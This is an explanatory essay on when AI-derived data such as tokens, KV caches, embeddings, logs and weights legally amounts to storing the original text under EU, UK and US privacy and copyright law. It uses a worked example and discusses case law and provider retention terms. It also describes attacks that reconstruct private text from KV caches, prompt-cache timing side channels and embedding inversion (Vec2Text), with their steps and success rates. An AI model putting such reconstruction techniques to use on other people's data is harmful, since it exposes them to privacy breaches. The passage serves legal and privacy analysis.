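# When data derived by an AI system counts as storing the original under privacy and copyright law

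## What an AI pipeline keeps, and what each law asks about it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system turns the text, images and recordings people give it into other data. A chatbot splits a document into numbered fragments, computes with them, writes a summary and records the exchange in a log. A search tool may turn the document into a list of numbers and compare it with other lists. A developer may later use the document to train a new model. Each of these products is a *derived representation*, meaning anything an AI system computes from content and keeps or uses in its place.

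Such products can raise questions under privacy law (called data protection law in Europe), which protects the people whom information concerns, and copyright law, which protects people who create original works. Legislators wrote the main statutes in both fields with objects such as customer databases and printed books in mind, so courts and regulators in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States now have to decide whether a derived representation still contains the original. If it does, a company may need a licence to make it, or may have to delete it on request.

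### One essay, step by step

Suppose a user uploads a 900-word personal essay to a chatbot and asks for a summary. The essay describes the year a friend, Hannah Pryce, recovered from a stroke. At six bytes a word, including the space, the file is about 5,400 bytes.

In *AI in EU Law*, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2026) divides the AI pipeline into three stages: training, model and output. *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post critical of a German ruling against OpenAI, divides it into five: ingestion and preprocessing, the training loop, the saved model, generation and retrieval, and logs and caches. The finer division is more useful here because text also survives in several places outside the model.

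The system first converts the file into tokens. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes these as numbers that stand for particular words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. English text yields roughly four tokens for every three words, so the essay becomes about 1,200 tokens, or 4,800 bytes at four bytes each. This changes only the format of the text, because the table used to convert words into tokens can also convert them back.

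The model then passes the tokens through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer produces new lists of numbers for each token, and the system keeps some of them in working memory to avoid recomputing them for every word of its reply. For example, a model with 32 layers that keeps 2,048 two-byte numbers per token in each layer needs 131,072 bytes for one token and about 157 million bytes for the essay, or about 29,000 times the size of the file. The system normally overwrites these numbers soon after it completes the reply, although a provider may cache some intermediate results for efficiency or safety review.

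If the service lets users search their documents, it also computes an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places the essay in a space where similar texts lie close together. A search for "illness and friendship" can then find the essay even if neither word occurs in it. An embedding of 1,536 four-byte numbers takes up 6,144 bytes, more than the essay itself. Splitting the essay into four passages and embedding each one produces 24,576 bytes. The search index often holds the passages as well. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) requires the text itself, because the system fetches documents at query time and gives them to the model to answer from. Wolters Kluwer therefore counts the index among the places that store real copies.

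The essay file consists of numbers (the usual encoding stores the letter *a* as 97), so being "only numbers" doesn't prevent embeddings and weights from containing someone's text, as is commonly argued. These sizes also show that the numbers derived from a text need not take up less space than the text itself. An embedding has room for the whole essay, but that doesn't prove the essay is in it. Embeddings are designed to measure how similar texts are, and how much of the wording they preserve has to be tested by experiment. Researchers have reconstructed short texts from them.

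The summary is perhaps 100 words long, or about 600 bytes. It goes to the user and usually also to a log, together with the prompt, the account and the time. The log may hold the essay word for word, and deleting the uploaded file does not necessarily delete the log entry.

The model itself changes only if the developer adds the essay to a set of training data. A model's *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it maps an input to an output. In the U.S. Copyright Office's account of training, the model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely next time. Training on the phrase "my friend Hannah Pryce" makes "Pryce" slightly more probable after "my friend Hannah". Training then adjusts the same weights for a vast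 number of other texts. The file that holds the weights does not grow, and no portion of it belongs to the essay alone. Most texts contribute only to general patterns in the weights. Some are memorised, which means the weights encode a passage strongly enough for the model to reproduce it. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) argues that memorisation happens during training, not when the model later outputs the passage.

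The table lists what exists after each step. The sizes are estimates for this example, and the durations are typical but vary with each provider's settings and policies.

| What exists | Approximate size | How long it lasts | Who can get at the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded file | 5,400 bytes | Until the user or provider deletes it | The user, and provider staff with access to storage |
| Tokens | 4,800 bytes | Usually the length of the request | The software that runs the model |
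| Values in working memory | 157 million bytes | Usually the length of the request, longer in a cache | The software that runs the model |
| Embedding | 6,144 bytes | As long as the essay stays in the index | Search software; no one by eye |
| Summary | 600 bytes | As long as the user keeps the conversation | The user, and anyone who receives it |
| Log entry | 6,000 bytes plus account details | The provider's retention period | Provider staff with permission |
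| Changed weights | No additional bytes | The life of the model | No one by eye; if the model has memorised a passage, possibly anyone who can prompt it |

The last row needs a qualification because some developers release their weights to the public instead of using them only in their own products. After a release, the developer can no longer control how long the weights last or who runs them.

### Privacy law: does it relate to a person?

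The EU's main privacy statute is the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, and the UK has kept its own version since leaving the EU. The United States has no single federal equivalent. Its state laws regulate "personal information", which is broadly similar to the GDPR's "personal data" but defined differently.

Under Article 4 of the GDPR, *personal data* means all information "relating to" a human being who is identified or identifiable. A person is identifiable if someone can identify them "directly or indirectly", for example by a name, location data, or factors specific to their physical, economic or social identity. The definition covers information in any format, whether or not it resembles the original document. A summary that leaves out Hannah Pryce's name but calls her the only vet on a named island still relates to an identifiable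 person.

Data can also be personal when no human can read it as it stands. According to the European Commission's *Application of the GDPR*, data that an organisation has encrypted or pseudonymised remains personal data if it can be used to re-identify someone. For embeddings and weights, most of the dispute is over whether they can be used this way and how difficult it would be.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing this definition as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the change to Article 4(1) would have meant that data is not necessarily personal even where someone could use it to identify an individual. The member states rejected the change and kept the existing definition in their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital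 rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament had not settled its position when White reported the following day, so the wording could still change.

The GDPR regulates the processing of personal data, which Article 4 defines as "any operation or set of operations" on such data, automated or not. Its examples include collection, storage, alteration, retrieval, use, disclosure, erasure and destruction. Storage is only one form of processing, so a company that stores nothing can still be subject to the GDPR. A chatbot that analyses the essay and discards it at once has still processed Hannah Pryce's data, and discarding it was processing too.

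The principle of *storage limitation*, in Article 5(1)(e), lets an organisation keep data "in a form which permits identification" of people for no longer than its purposes require. The rule sets no fixed period. Because it covers only data in that form, a provider can comply by removing the link to the person and keeping the rest, if it can really remove the link. The rights of access and erasure also depend on there being data left to hand over or delete. Hannah Pryce can get little from a request about values that vanished from working memory last month, but could get more if the request concerned a log entry, an embedding, or weights, if weights count as personal data at all.

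She has these rights even though she has never used the chatbot and may not know that the essay exists. Consent under the GDPR must express the data subject's own wishes, so the user's agreement to the provider's terms does not count as her consent, and the provider needs another legal ground. Hacker writes that AI developers typically rely on legitimate interests, which requires that the aim be legitimate, that the processing be necessary for it, and that the rights of the people concerned not outweigh it.

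### Copyright law: is the expression there?

Copyright protects an author's expression but not the underlying facts or ideas. The user owns the copyright in the essay they wrote, and Hannah Pryce, whose life it describes, has no share in it. The first question in a copyright dispute over a derived representation is whether anyone has copied protected expression. If so, the second is whether an exception excuses the copying.

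In EU copyright law, the first step is to decide whether a work has been reproduced. Article 2 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/29/EC* (2001), known as the InfoSoc Directive, gives authors control over "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent reproduction" of their works "by any means and in any form", in whole or in part. In *Infopaq v DDF* (2009), the European Court of Justice (ECJ), the EU's highest court, held that parts of a work are protected because they share the originality of the whole. An extract of eleven words can be protected if it reflects the author's own intellectual creation. Keeping a single distinctive sentence of the essay anywhere in the pipeline could therefore count as reproduction.

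US copyright law instead uses the concepts of copies and fixation. Section 101 of the federal statute, in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, defines a copy as a material object that holds a fixed work, whatever technology put it there, if people can perceive or reproduce the work from that object directly or "with the aid of a machine or device". Needing software to extract the text is therefore no defence in itself. A work is *fixed* only if its embodiment is stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it "for a period of more than transitory duration".

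EU and US law differ on the brief copies a computer makes while it works. The EU definition includes temporary copies, but Article 5(1) of the InfoSoc Directive exempts some of them. To qualify, a copy must be transient or incidental and an integral and essential part of a technological process. Its sole purpose must be to enable a lawful use or an intermediary's transmission in a network, and it must have no independent economic significance. In the United States, an embodiment that is too brief is not fixed, so the provider needs no exception for it.

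Section 101 also defines a *derivative work*, a narrower category than a derived representation. It is a work "based upon one or more preexisting works", such as a translation, an abridgment or a condensation. An embedding is a derived representation, but being computed from a preexisting work does not by itself make it a derivative work. A summary that closely follows the essay's structure and phrasing is more likely to be one.

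At the second step, the main EU rule for AI is the *text and data mining (TDM) exception*. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) defines text and data mining as any automated analysis of digital text and data that aims to generate information, including "patterns, trends and correlations". Article 4 permits copies of lawfully accessible works for this purpose unless the rightholder has expressly reserved the use, for instance by machine-readable means for online content. A company may keep the copies only for as long as the mining requires. Copyright law therefore has its own retention limit, which depends on the purpose of the analysis and not on whether the data identifies anyone.

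The US counterpart is *fair use*. Under the sequence in Sidley's *Generative AI Meets Copyright Scrutiny*, the rightholder first shows copying that would ordinarily infringe, and the court then decides whether fair use excuses it. Section 107, in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, lists four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the work; the amount and substantiality of the portion used; and the effect on the work's market or value. The congressional report on the provision said that no generally applicable definition was possible and that each case must be decided on its own facts. A finding of fair use means that the copying was lawful in the circumstances, not that no copy was made, so a different use of the same copy could still infringe.

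### Where the answers part

The log entry in the example falls under copyright law because it contains the essay's wording, and under the GDPR because it names the user's friend, Hannah Pryce. Permission under one law does not carry over to the other. The user can license the provider to copy the essay, but that licence does not settle Pryce's claims under the GDPR.

A one-line paraphrase in the summary might read, "Hannah Pryce had a stroke in the spring and was back at work by Christmas." This sentence relates to an identified person and is data concerning health. Hacker notes that a general balancing of interests is not enough for such data and that the GDPR requires a specific exception. The sentence repeats facts from the essay but none of its expression, so it may well be personal data without being a copy. It would remain personal data even if the provider deleted every other trace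 of the essay.

A poem can produce the opposite result. Suppose the essay ends with twelve lines about a frozen river that have circulated online for years without a name. Under section 101, an anonymous work is one whose copies identify no natural person as author, and it can still be in copyright. Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated often in their training data, so a model might reproduce all twelve lines. Their expression would then be recoverable from the model, and a court would have to consider whether the weights are a copy. The GDPR would not apply, because a description of a river relates to no identifiable person. However, in *Breyer* the EU's highest court considered the means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone, so if an old forum account led from the lines to a living writer, the unchanged poem could become personal data.

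## Data processed for a moment and then discarded

The essay's tokens and the values in working memory may exist for only a few seconds. A copy that brief can fall outside US copyright law or within an EU exception, but the GDPR still applies to personal data held for that long. Some narrower US privacy rules depend on whether a company keeps the data.

### What exists while a model answers

The numbers that the system keeps in working memory while it summarises the essay are called the *key-value cache*, or KV cache. The model uses a token's "key" to calculate how relevant that token is to each later one, and the token's "value" contains the information that the model then passes forward.

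The size of the cache depends on the model's design. Kfir and Kfir (2026) calculate in *KV-LTM* that it takes about 31,000 to 328,000 bytes per token across a range of standard designs, which comes to 37 million to 393 million bytes for the essay.

OpenAI tells developers that its cache stores "key-value (KV) tensors, not the tokens themselves" (a tensor is an array of numbers). That describes the format correctly, but storing text as tensors does not make it unrecoverable. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different texts produce different internal states in the usual kind of language model, and presents an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input from those states.

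*Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that reconstruct text from the KV cache. In the most effective one, the attacker guesses the text one token at a time. To find what follows "my friend Hannah", the attacker runs a copy of the model on one candidate token after another and compares the resulting numbers with those in the cache. The numbers for "Pryce" match far more closely than those for the other candidates, so the attacker adds "Pryce" to the text and moves on to the next position.

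The researchers tried this on 1,000 real chatbot conversations, using models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. An attacker who had the model's exact weights and had studied its cached numbers beforehand recovered the text almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.977 on a scale of word overlap from 0 to 1. Scores ranged from about 0.36 to 0.84 without that preparation, and fell to nearly zero when the attacker used the weights of a different model. An outsider who stole a cache from a closed model would therefore learn little by this method, but the provider has both the cache and the weights.

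Providers often keep the KV cache after the reply, as a *prompt cache*, so that a later request beginning with the same text takes less computation. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists lifetimes of five minutes and one hour. OpenAI lets developers choose a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes or 12 hours on its newer models. It caches only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens, and the essay is just long enough to qualify.

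A prompt cache can also leak information to other customers. A reply starts sooner when the cache already holds the beginning of the prompt, so a stranger could guess at someone else's prompt, submit the guess and time the response. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported caches shared across all users at seven providers, including OpenAI. According to *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026), most providers now keep a separate cache for each account or organisation. Even with a shared cache, the danger is limited because timing can only confirm a guess. Luo and colleagues consider it infeasible to guess even a block of 16 tokens blindly.

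KV caches may eventually be stored long term. Kfir and Kfir propose keeping them as a personal assistant's long-term memory, alongside the original conversations. They estimate that this would take 0.34 to 3.6 terabytes per user each year, compared with about 49 megabytes for the text alone.

### What providers keep under "zero data retention"

Safety logs are usually kept longer than caches. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of requests to its programming interface (API) for up to 30 days to detect abuse. These logs may include prompts, responses and the results of automated checks on them. Business customers can apply for *zero data retention*, a contractual arrangement that, with some exceptions, keeps their content out of these logs. The table compares OpenAI's terms with those in Anthropic's *API and data retention* and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

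| Provider | Prompt cache | Safety logs without the arrangement | What can remain under zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 24 hours, encrypted, on the machine that ran the request | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law or protection from harm requires it | The cache; images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material; data in excluded features such as file storage and batch jobs |
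| Anthropic | Five minutes or one hour, in memory | 30 days for the Fable and Mythos models | The cache; flagged conversations for up to two years; data in excluded features such as file storage and code execution |
| Google Cloud | Up to 24 hours, in memory or in durable storage | Up to 90 days for prompts flagged as suspicious, under its standard online terms | The cache, unless the customer turns it off; queries sent to Google Search for up to 3 days; prompts and outputs used with Google Maps for 30 days |

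None of these arrangements covers someone who uploads an essay through an ordinary consumer account. For businesses, "zero" retention means Anthropic promises not to store prompts or responses "at rest" (in durable storage) after it returns the reply, so a cache in memory does not break the promise. The company also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which are derived from the conversation but don't contain its text.

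Providers have become less willing to go without logs for their most capable models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that 30-day retention is essential for catching attacks "that span multiple requests". Each request in such an attack may look harmless, so a system that discards every exchange will miss the pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic now both let eligible businesses store the safety data themselves.

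Google Cloud may log prompts and responses for one specialised version of Gemini for up to 30 days. It regards this as consistent with zero data retention for customers that have negotiated a master agreement, because the logs sit inside the customer's own environment and Google's staff have no right to review them. A service labelled "zero retention" can therefore still keep records, so the provider's list of exceptions is more useful for a legal assessment than the label.

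### When a copy in memory counts in US copyright law

The law on temporary copies matters most when a user pastes in someone else's work, such as a newspaper article, or when a system fetches such a work itself for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Perkins Coie notes that, in the Copyright Office's view, fetching works for RAG may also be prima facie infringement.

The leading case for treating data in memory as a copy is *MAI Systems v. Peak Computer* (1993). Peak repaired computers made by MAI. When Peak's technicians switched on a customer's machine, MAI's copyrighted operating software loaded into random-access memory (RAM). Peak argued that the software was not fixed because RAM loses its contents when the power goes off. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, disagreed. In a passage quoted in Digital Law Online's *RAM Copies*,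 the court reasoned that because Peak could load the software, view the system's error log and diagnose the fault, the software must have been stable enough to be perceived for more than a transitory period.

Applying this reasoning to every use of RAM would have awkward consequences. Digital Law Online cites a 1997 law that made it a crime to wilfully reproduce works worth more than $1,000 within 180 days. On a literal reading, someone who ran a $100 program eleven times in that period would have made eleven copies worth $1,100 in total. Senator Orrin Hatch told the Senate that the bill was not meant to count copies this way, but his statement did not change the definition of a copy.

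The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reached a different result in *Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc.* (2008), where data was held for a shorter period. Cablevision, a cable company, planned to let customers record programmes on its central servers. The system passed every channel through two buffers, whether or not anyone had asked to record. One buffer held up to 1.2 seconds of programming and the other 0.1 seconds, and new data constantly overwrote the old.

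The court divided fixation into an *embodiment* requirement, that someone can perceive or reproduce the work from the medium, and a *duration* requirement, that the work stays there for more than a transitory period. Cablevision's buffers met the embodiment requirement because every second of each programme passed through them and the system could copy it from there. They did not meet the duration requirement because no data remained for more than 1.2 seconds and the system automatically overwrote the data as soon as it had processed it.

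The Second Circuit distinguished *MAI* rather than rejecting it. It read the case as a decision about embodiment in which nobody had disputed duration, probably because the software had stayed in memory for at least several minutes. It also approved of an earlier ruling that contrasted a program running "for minutes or longer" with one that a user shuts down within seconds. But it refused to follow the Copyright Office's 2001 view that a work is fixed unless it disappears too fast for anyone to copy it, because that view would give the words "transitory duration" no effect.

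These decisions don't settle whether a copy that lasts between 1.2 seconds and several minutes counts as fixed, or whether duration is all that matters. Stanford CIS (2008) notes that the Fourth Circuit, in *CoStar v. LoopNet* (2004), had interpreted fixation qualitatively. Under that approach, a copy that exists only while data is on its way to someone else is transitory because of its function as well as how briefly it lasts.

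An AI prompt often falls into the unsettled period. A court could decide either way if, for example, a chatbot takes twenty seconds to summarise a pasted article. Cablevision's buffers lost each piece of data once the system had processed it, but the KV cache keeps the entry for the article's first word until the summary is finished, because the model uses it throughout. The article is also not in transit to another recipient. However, twenty seconds is closer to the time Cablevision's buffers held data than to the length of a repair session, and the cache is overwritten automatically.

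A prompt cache that lasts from five minutes to a day is much more likely to meet the duration requirement. Embodiment is the harder question because the cache contains no readable words. Luo and colleagues' experiments suggest that the cache can still meet the embodiment requirement, because section 101 accepts a work that people can perceive only with the aid of a machine.

Even if a copy exists, the provider may not have made it. The Second Circuit also held that when a Cablevision customer pressed "record", the customer, not the company, made the copy on the hard disk. An AI provider could argue that its users make the copies when they paste in an article. The argument is weaker for caching, which the provider designs and often runs by default, as Cablevision did with its buffers. If the provider did make a copy, it could still claim fair use.

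### The EU exception for temporary copies

EU law sets no minimum duration for a reproduction, so disputes are usually about whether the exception for temporary copies in Article 5(1) of the InfoSoc Directive applies. A copy must meet all five conditions to qualify for the exception. Section 28A of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 contains a similar exception.

The ECJ first applied the conditions in detail in *Infopaq*, the 2009 case about eleven-word extracts. Infopaq, a Danish media-monitoring company, searched newspapers for words that its customers had chosen. Telif Akademi's *Judgment of the Court of 16 July 2009, C-5/08, Infopaq I* reproduces the steps. The company scanned each article as an image, converted the image to text and deleted the image. It then captured every search word with the five words on either side, deleted the text file and printed the results on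 a cover sheet. The printout was not transient, because it would last until someone threw it away, so the ECJ concluded that Infopaq needed the rightholders' consent.

*Public Relations Consultants Association v Newspaper Licensing Agency* (2014), usually called *Meltwater*, had the opposite outcome. Meltwater sent its clients online reports on press coverage, and the newspapers' licensing agency argued that the clients needed a licence just to view them. Viewing a web page creates one copy on the screen and another in the browser's cache. The ECJ held that Article 5(1) covers both, so people can read lawfully published web pages without a licence for those copies.

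How the law treats an AI prompt depends on which copy of it is at issue. Copies in working memory and prompt caches are temporary, since the system deletes them automatically. Even a log kept for 30 days is temporary in the ordinary sense of the word.

A copy must also be *transient or incidental*. Under *Infopaq*, a copy is transient if it lasts only as long as the technological process requires and is then deleted without human intervention. Values that a system overwrites after replying meet this test. A cache kept for hours in case of another request is less clearly transient but could still be incidental. In *Meltwater*, the ECJ accepted browser caches as incidental because they had no existence or purpose independent of browsing. A safety log is neither transient nor incidental, because it is kept for investigations that may begin weeks after the model has answered.

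The copy must be an *integral and essential part of a technological process*, but the process need not be impossible without it. In *Meltwater*, caching qualified because the internet could not work correctly and efficiently without it. There is a strong argument that a KV cache also qualifies, because language models would be far slower if they recomputed every earlier token for each new word.

The copy's *sole purpose* must be to enable a lawful use or an intermediary's transmission in a network. In its second *Infopaq* ruling (2012), the ECJ treated a use as lawful if the rightholder has authorised it or the law does not restrict it, and accepted drafting newspaper summaries on that basis. Asking a chatbot to summarise an article that the user may lawfully read is similar. Summarising a pirated article is different, because in *Stichting Brein v Wullems* (2017) the ECJ refused to apply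 the exception to films streamed from unauthorised sources. A provider that also saves the prompt to train future models would struggle to show that answering the user was its sole purpose.

Finally, the copy must have *no independent economic significance*. The ECJ ruled in 2012 that the copy must not generate profit beyond what comes from the lawful use, and that the process must not modify the work. Prompt caching makes both points debatable. OpenAI charges 1.25 times its normal input price to write a 30-minute cache entry and 2.5 times for 12 hours, then gives a large discount when a later request reuses the entry. A publisher could argue that OpenAI is selling the stored copy, but the better view is probably that customers pay for saved computation, which they get only when they use the text again. Infopaq's conversion of images into text did not prevent it from relying on the exception,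 but the numbers in a KV cache differ much more from the original, and the ECJ has not considered that kind of modification.

Ordinary processing of a lawfully obtained text has a good chance of falling within Article 5(1), and prompt caching has a reasonable chance. Logs fall outside it, so a provider needs a licence or another exception to keep a third party's article in one.

### Privacy law and data deleted at once

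Two cases about police surveillance show courts rejecting the argument that immediate deletion makes the processing of personal data harmless.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in December 2018 that automatic number-plate checks by the Bavarian police interfered with the rights of every driver checked, even when there was no match. Cameras photographed passing cars, and software compared the plates with lists of wanted vehicles. If a plate didn't match, the system deleted it immediately. In 2008 the same court had said that such checks did not interfere with a driver's rights when no match occurred. It changed its position because the police had deliberately checked every driver, including those they had no reason to suspect, and it held that the check itself interfered with each driver's right to control information about themselves. The court struck down parts of the Bavarian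 law but did not ban the checks.

The court kept one exception, under which a system does not interfere with constitutional rights if it captures data unintentionally, for purely technical reasons, and discards it at once without the authorities having any interest in it. An AI developer might compare this to the stray personal details in a long document that a user uploads for some other reason. The comparison has limited value because the decision concerned rights against the state, and the GDPR's definition of processing contains no such exception for companies.

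*R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* concerned a police force that used cameras to scan faces in public crowds between 2017 and 2018. Its software computed a biometric template (a numerical description of a face) for each person, compared it with a watchlist and automatically deleted it if there was no match. The force estimated that it may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was not on a watchlist but believed the cameras had scanned him while shopping in Cardiff and again at a protest.

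In 2019 the High Court found that the scans engaged the right to private life, although the software discarded the templates almost instantly and no officer ever saw them. It also held that the force was processing the biometric data of everyone scanned, including people who matched nobody on the list, but it considered the scheme lawful. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2020, mainly because the rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. Quick deletion limited the intrusion on passers-by, but the force still needed an adequate legal basis for scanning them.

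The same reasoning applies to Hannah Pryce's medical history. If the chatbot deletes the essay as soon as it has answered, the information is less likely to be leaked or reused, which counts in the provider's favour when the GDPR requires it to weigh interests. The provider still needs a legal ground and, for health data, a specific exception.

### US privacy rules that depend on storage or timing

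Some US privacy rules are more lenient when data is deleted promptly. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) generally requires online services for children to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information, including voice recordings, from a child under 13. In 2017 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, said it would not act against services that used a recording only to replace typed words and then deleted it. In 2025 the FTC added a version of this policy to the COPPA Rule.

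Under the revised rule, a service may collect a recording without parental consent if it collects no other personal information with it and uses it only to respond to the child's specific request. The service must not disclose the recording and must delete it immediately after responding. A voice assistant can therefore record a child asking how far away the Moon is, answer the question and delete the audio. If the company keeps the recording to improve its speech recognition, it loses the exemption. It also cannot use the exemption to collect a child's name or address by voice. The GDPR would apply whether the company deleted the recording or kept it, if the company could identify the child.

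Wiretap law instead distinguishes between acquiring a message while it is being sent and obtaining it from storage. The federal Wiretap Act covers interception, and the Stored Communications Act covers unauthorised access to stored messages. In *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002), the Ninth Circuit held that acquiring an electronic message counts as interception only if it happens during transmission. The distinction is less clear when computers briefly store a message on its way to the recipient. In *United States v. Councilman* (2005), the First Circuit held that the Wiretap Act can still protect an email during this temporary storage.

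Processing data live can therefore expose a company to more liability than reading it later. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had phoned companies such as Verizon sued Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They alleged that Google's AI call-centre software listened to their conversations, transcribed them in real time and suggested replies to the human agent. They sued under California's wiretap law, which prohibits a third party from reading or learning the contents of a communication in transit without the consent of everyone involved.

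Google argued that it was only supplying a tool, much like a tape recorder, to the companies that people had called. Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case. She held that software can count as a third party if its supplier is capable of using the conversations for its own purposes, and that the callers did not have to show that Google had done so. Deleting each transcript at the end of the call would not by itself have defeated their claim. When someone types directly to a chatbot, however, its provider is usually a party to the exchange and not an eavesdropper.

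### When a court stops the deletion

A court can prevent a company from deleting data it has promised to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles to train models, and other publishers and authors brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted to search ChatGPT's outputs for copies of their work, and worried that users who had obtained such copies would delete the evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep, until further notice from the court, all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

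OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. The order required OpenAI to keep them, including "temporary" chats, for users of ChatGPT's free and ordinary paid versions. It also had to keep most API data. The company said the order did not affect its Enterprise and Edu products or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI had never stored the prompts and responses of those API customers, so it had no logs to preserve.

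OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments, and several users tried to intervene. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The parties later agreed to end it, and on 9 October Judge Wang approved their agreement, which released OpenAI from preserving new logs from 26 September onwards. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already preserved, as well as future logs from accounts the publishers had identified.

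The dispute over users' chats continued after the preservation order ended. In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had drawn the sample from chats dated December 2022 to November 2024, which were separate from the deleted chats it began preserving in May 2025.

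A court can order a company to keep data it would otherwise delete, as well as to delete data it wants to keep. If the user had uploaded the essay to a personal ChatGPT account in June 2025 and deleted the conversation that evening, a court order in a lawsuit about newspaper articles would have required OpenAI to keep the essay's description of Hannah Pryce's stroke.

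## Embeddings and biometric templates

An embedding usually lasts much longer than the copies in working memory, because a search index needs these lists of numbers, usually called *vectors*, for as long as people search it. A company that deletes its users' documents but keeps the vectors may believe it no longer holds the content. Researchers have tested that belief by trying to turn vectors back into text. Courts and regulators have mostly dealt with biometric templates, an older, related kind of data.

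### How an encoder places a text

An *encoder* is a model that computes embeddings. It splits a text into tokens, computes a list of numbers for each token in the context of the others, and combines these lists into one vector of fixed length, often by averaging them. Developers train it on pairs of related texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it, until related texts produce vectors that point in similar directions. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small normally produces 1,536 numbers, whether the input is a sentence or several pages.

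Search software compares two vectors by their *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the vectors number by number and adds the products, and the bottom line multiplies the vectors' lengths. The fraction equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

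Suppose an encoder produces only three numbers per text. It gives a passage of the essay about Hannah Pryce the vector (2, 1, 2), the query "illness and friendship" the vector (1, 2, 2), and a page about income tax the vector (2, −2, 1). Each vector has length 3, since the squares of its numbers add up to 9. The essay and the query score (2 + 2 + 4) / 9, or about 0.89. The tax page and the query score (2 − 4 + 2) / 9, or 0. The search therefore returns the essay.

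Many vector databases store each passage of text with its vector because retrieval-augmented generation needs both. Chroma and Weaviate, for example, can keep the two in the same record. Privacy and copyright law treat that text like any other stored copy.

Some companies send only the vectors to a hosting service. The service returns the ID number of the best match, and the company looks up the text in its own files. What the host holds then depends on what someone can extract from the vectors alone.

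### Turning vectors back into text

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, treated inversion as a search for the text whose embedding is closest to the stolen one. Trying every text is impossible because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10^143 sequences of 32 tokens.

The Vec2Text method uses two trained models. The first generates a guess at the original text from its vector. The attacker runs the guess through the encoder, and the second model uses the difference between the two vectors to correct the guess. The attacker can repeat this step many times. For a one-sentence biography of the German painter Nabo Gass, the first guess had the right name but the wrong birthplace and date of birth, and its similarity to the target was 0.85. The fourth correction matched the original exactly.

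The researchers trained the attack on five million Wikipedia passages and tested it on 32-token passages embedded with GTR-base, a freely available encoder. The attack's first guess never matched the original text exactly. After 50 rounds of correction, it recovered 40.6% of the texts exactly, or 92% when it also kept several candidate texts in each round. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), a reproduction study, obtained similar scores for a single round of correction.

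Vec2Text was also tested on extracts from hospital notes in which other researchers had filled in fake names where the real ones had been removed. It reproduced only 26% of the extracts exactly but recovered 89% of the full names. The name recovery rate matters more for privacy law, because a garbled sentence still reveals someone's health if it has the right name and illness.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted Vec2Text to newer commercial encoders from OpenAI and Mistral. They used texts of 60 to 80 characters and a much lighter search, with at most five corrections and one candidate at a time.

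| Study | Encoder | Text | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base | Wikipedia passages, 32 tokens | 92% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages, about 32 tokens | 60.9% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages, about 81 tokens | 8% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Health-related prompts, 60–80 characters | 47.4% |
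| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Wikipedia passages, 60–80 characters | 14.4% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | Mistral mistral-embed | Health-related prompts, 60–80 characters | 31.6% |

The high score for health prompts may be partly due to stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which a language model can guess with little help from the vector. Elaasar and Lopes did not test this by running the attack without the vector. They also did not measure how often the attack recovered names, and their prompts were not patient records. The lower scores do not prove that newer encoders are safer, because a longer search made a large difference in the 2023 experiments.

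### What makes inversion harder

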